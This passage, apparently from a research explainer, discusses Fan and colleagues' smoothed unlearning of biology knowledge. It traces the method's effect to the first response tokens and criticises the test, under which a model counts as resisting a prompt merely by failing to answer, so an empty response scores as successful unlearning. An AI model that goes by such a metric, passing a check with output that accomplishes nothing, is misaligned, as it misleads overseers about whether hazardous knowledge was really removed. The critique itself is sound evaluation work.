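Fan and colleagues trace the difference to the first few tokens of the response. After plain unlearning, the model's predictions for those tokens remain close to the original model's, while those of the smoothed versions already differ. But in this test, a model counts as resisting a prompt if it simply fails to give the correct answer. In one of their published examples, the SAM-trained model's response to a biology question contains no words, yet counts as successful unlearning.
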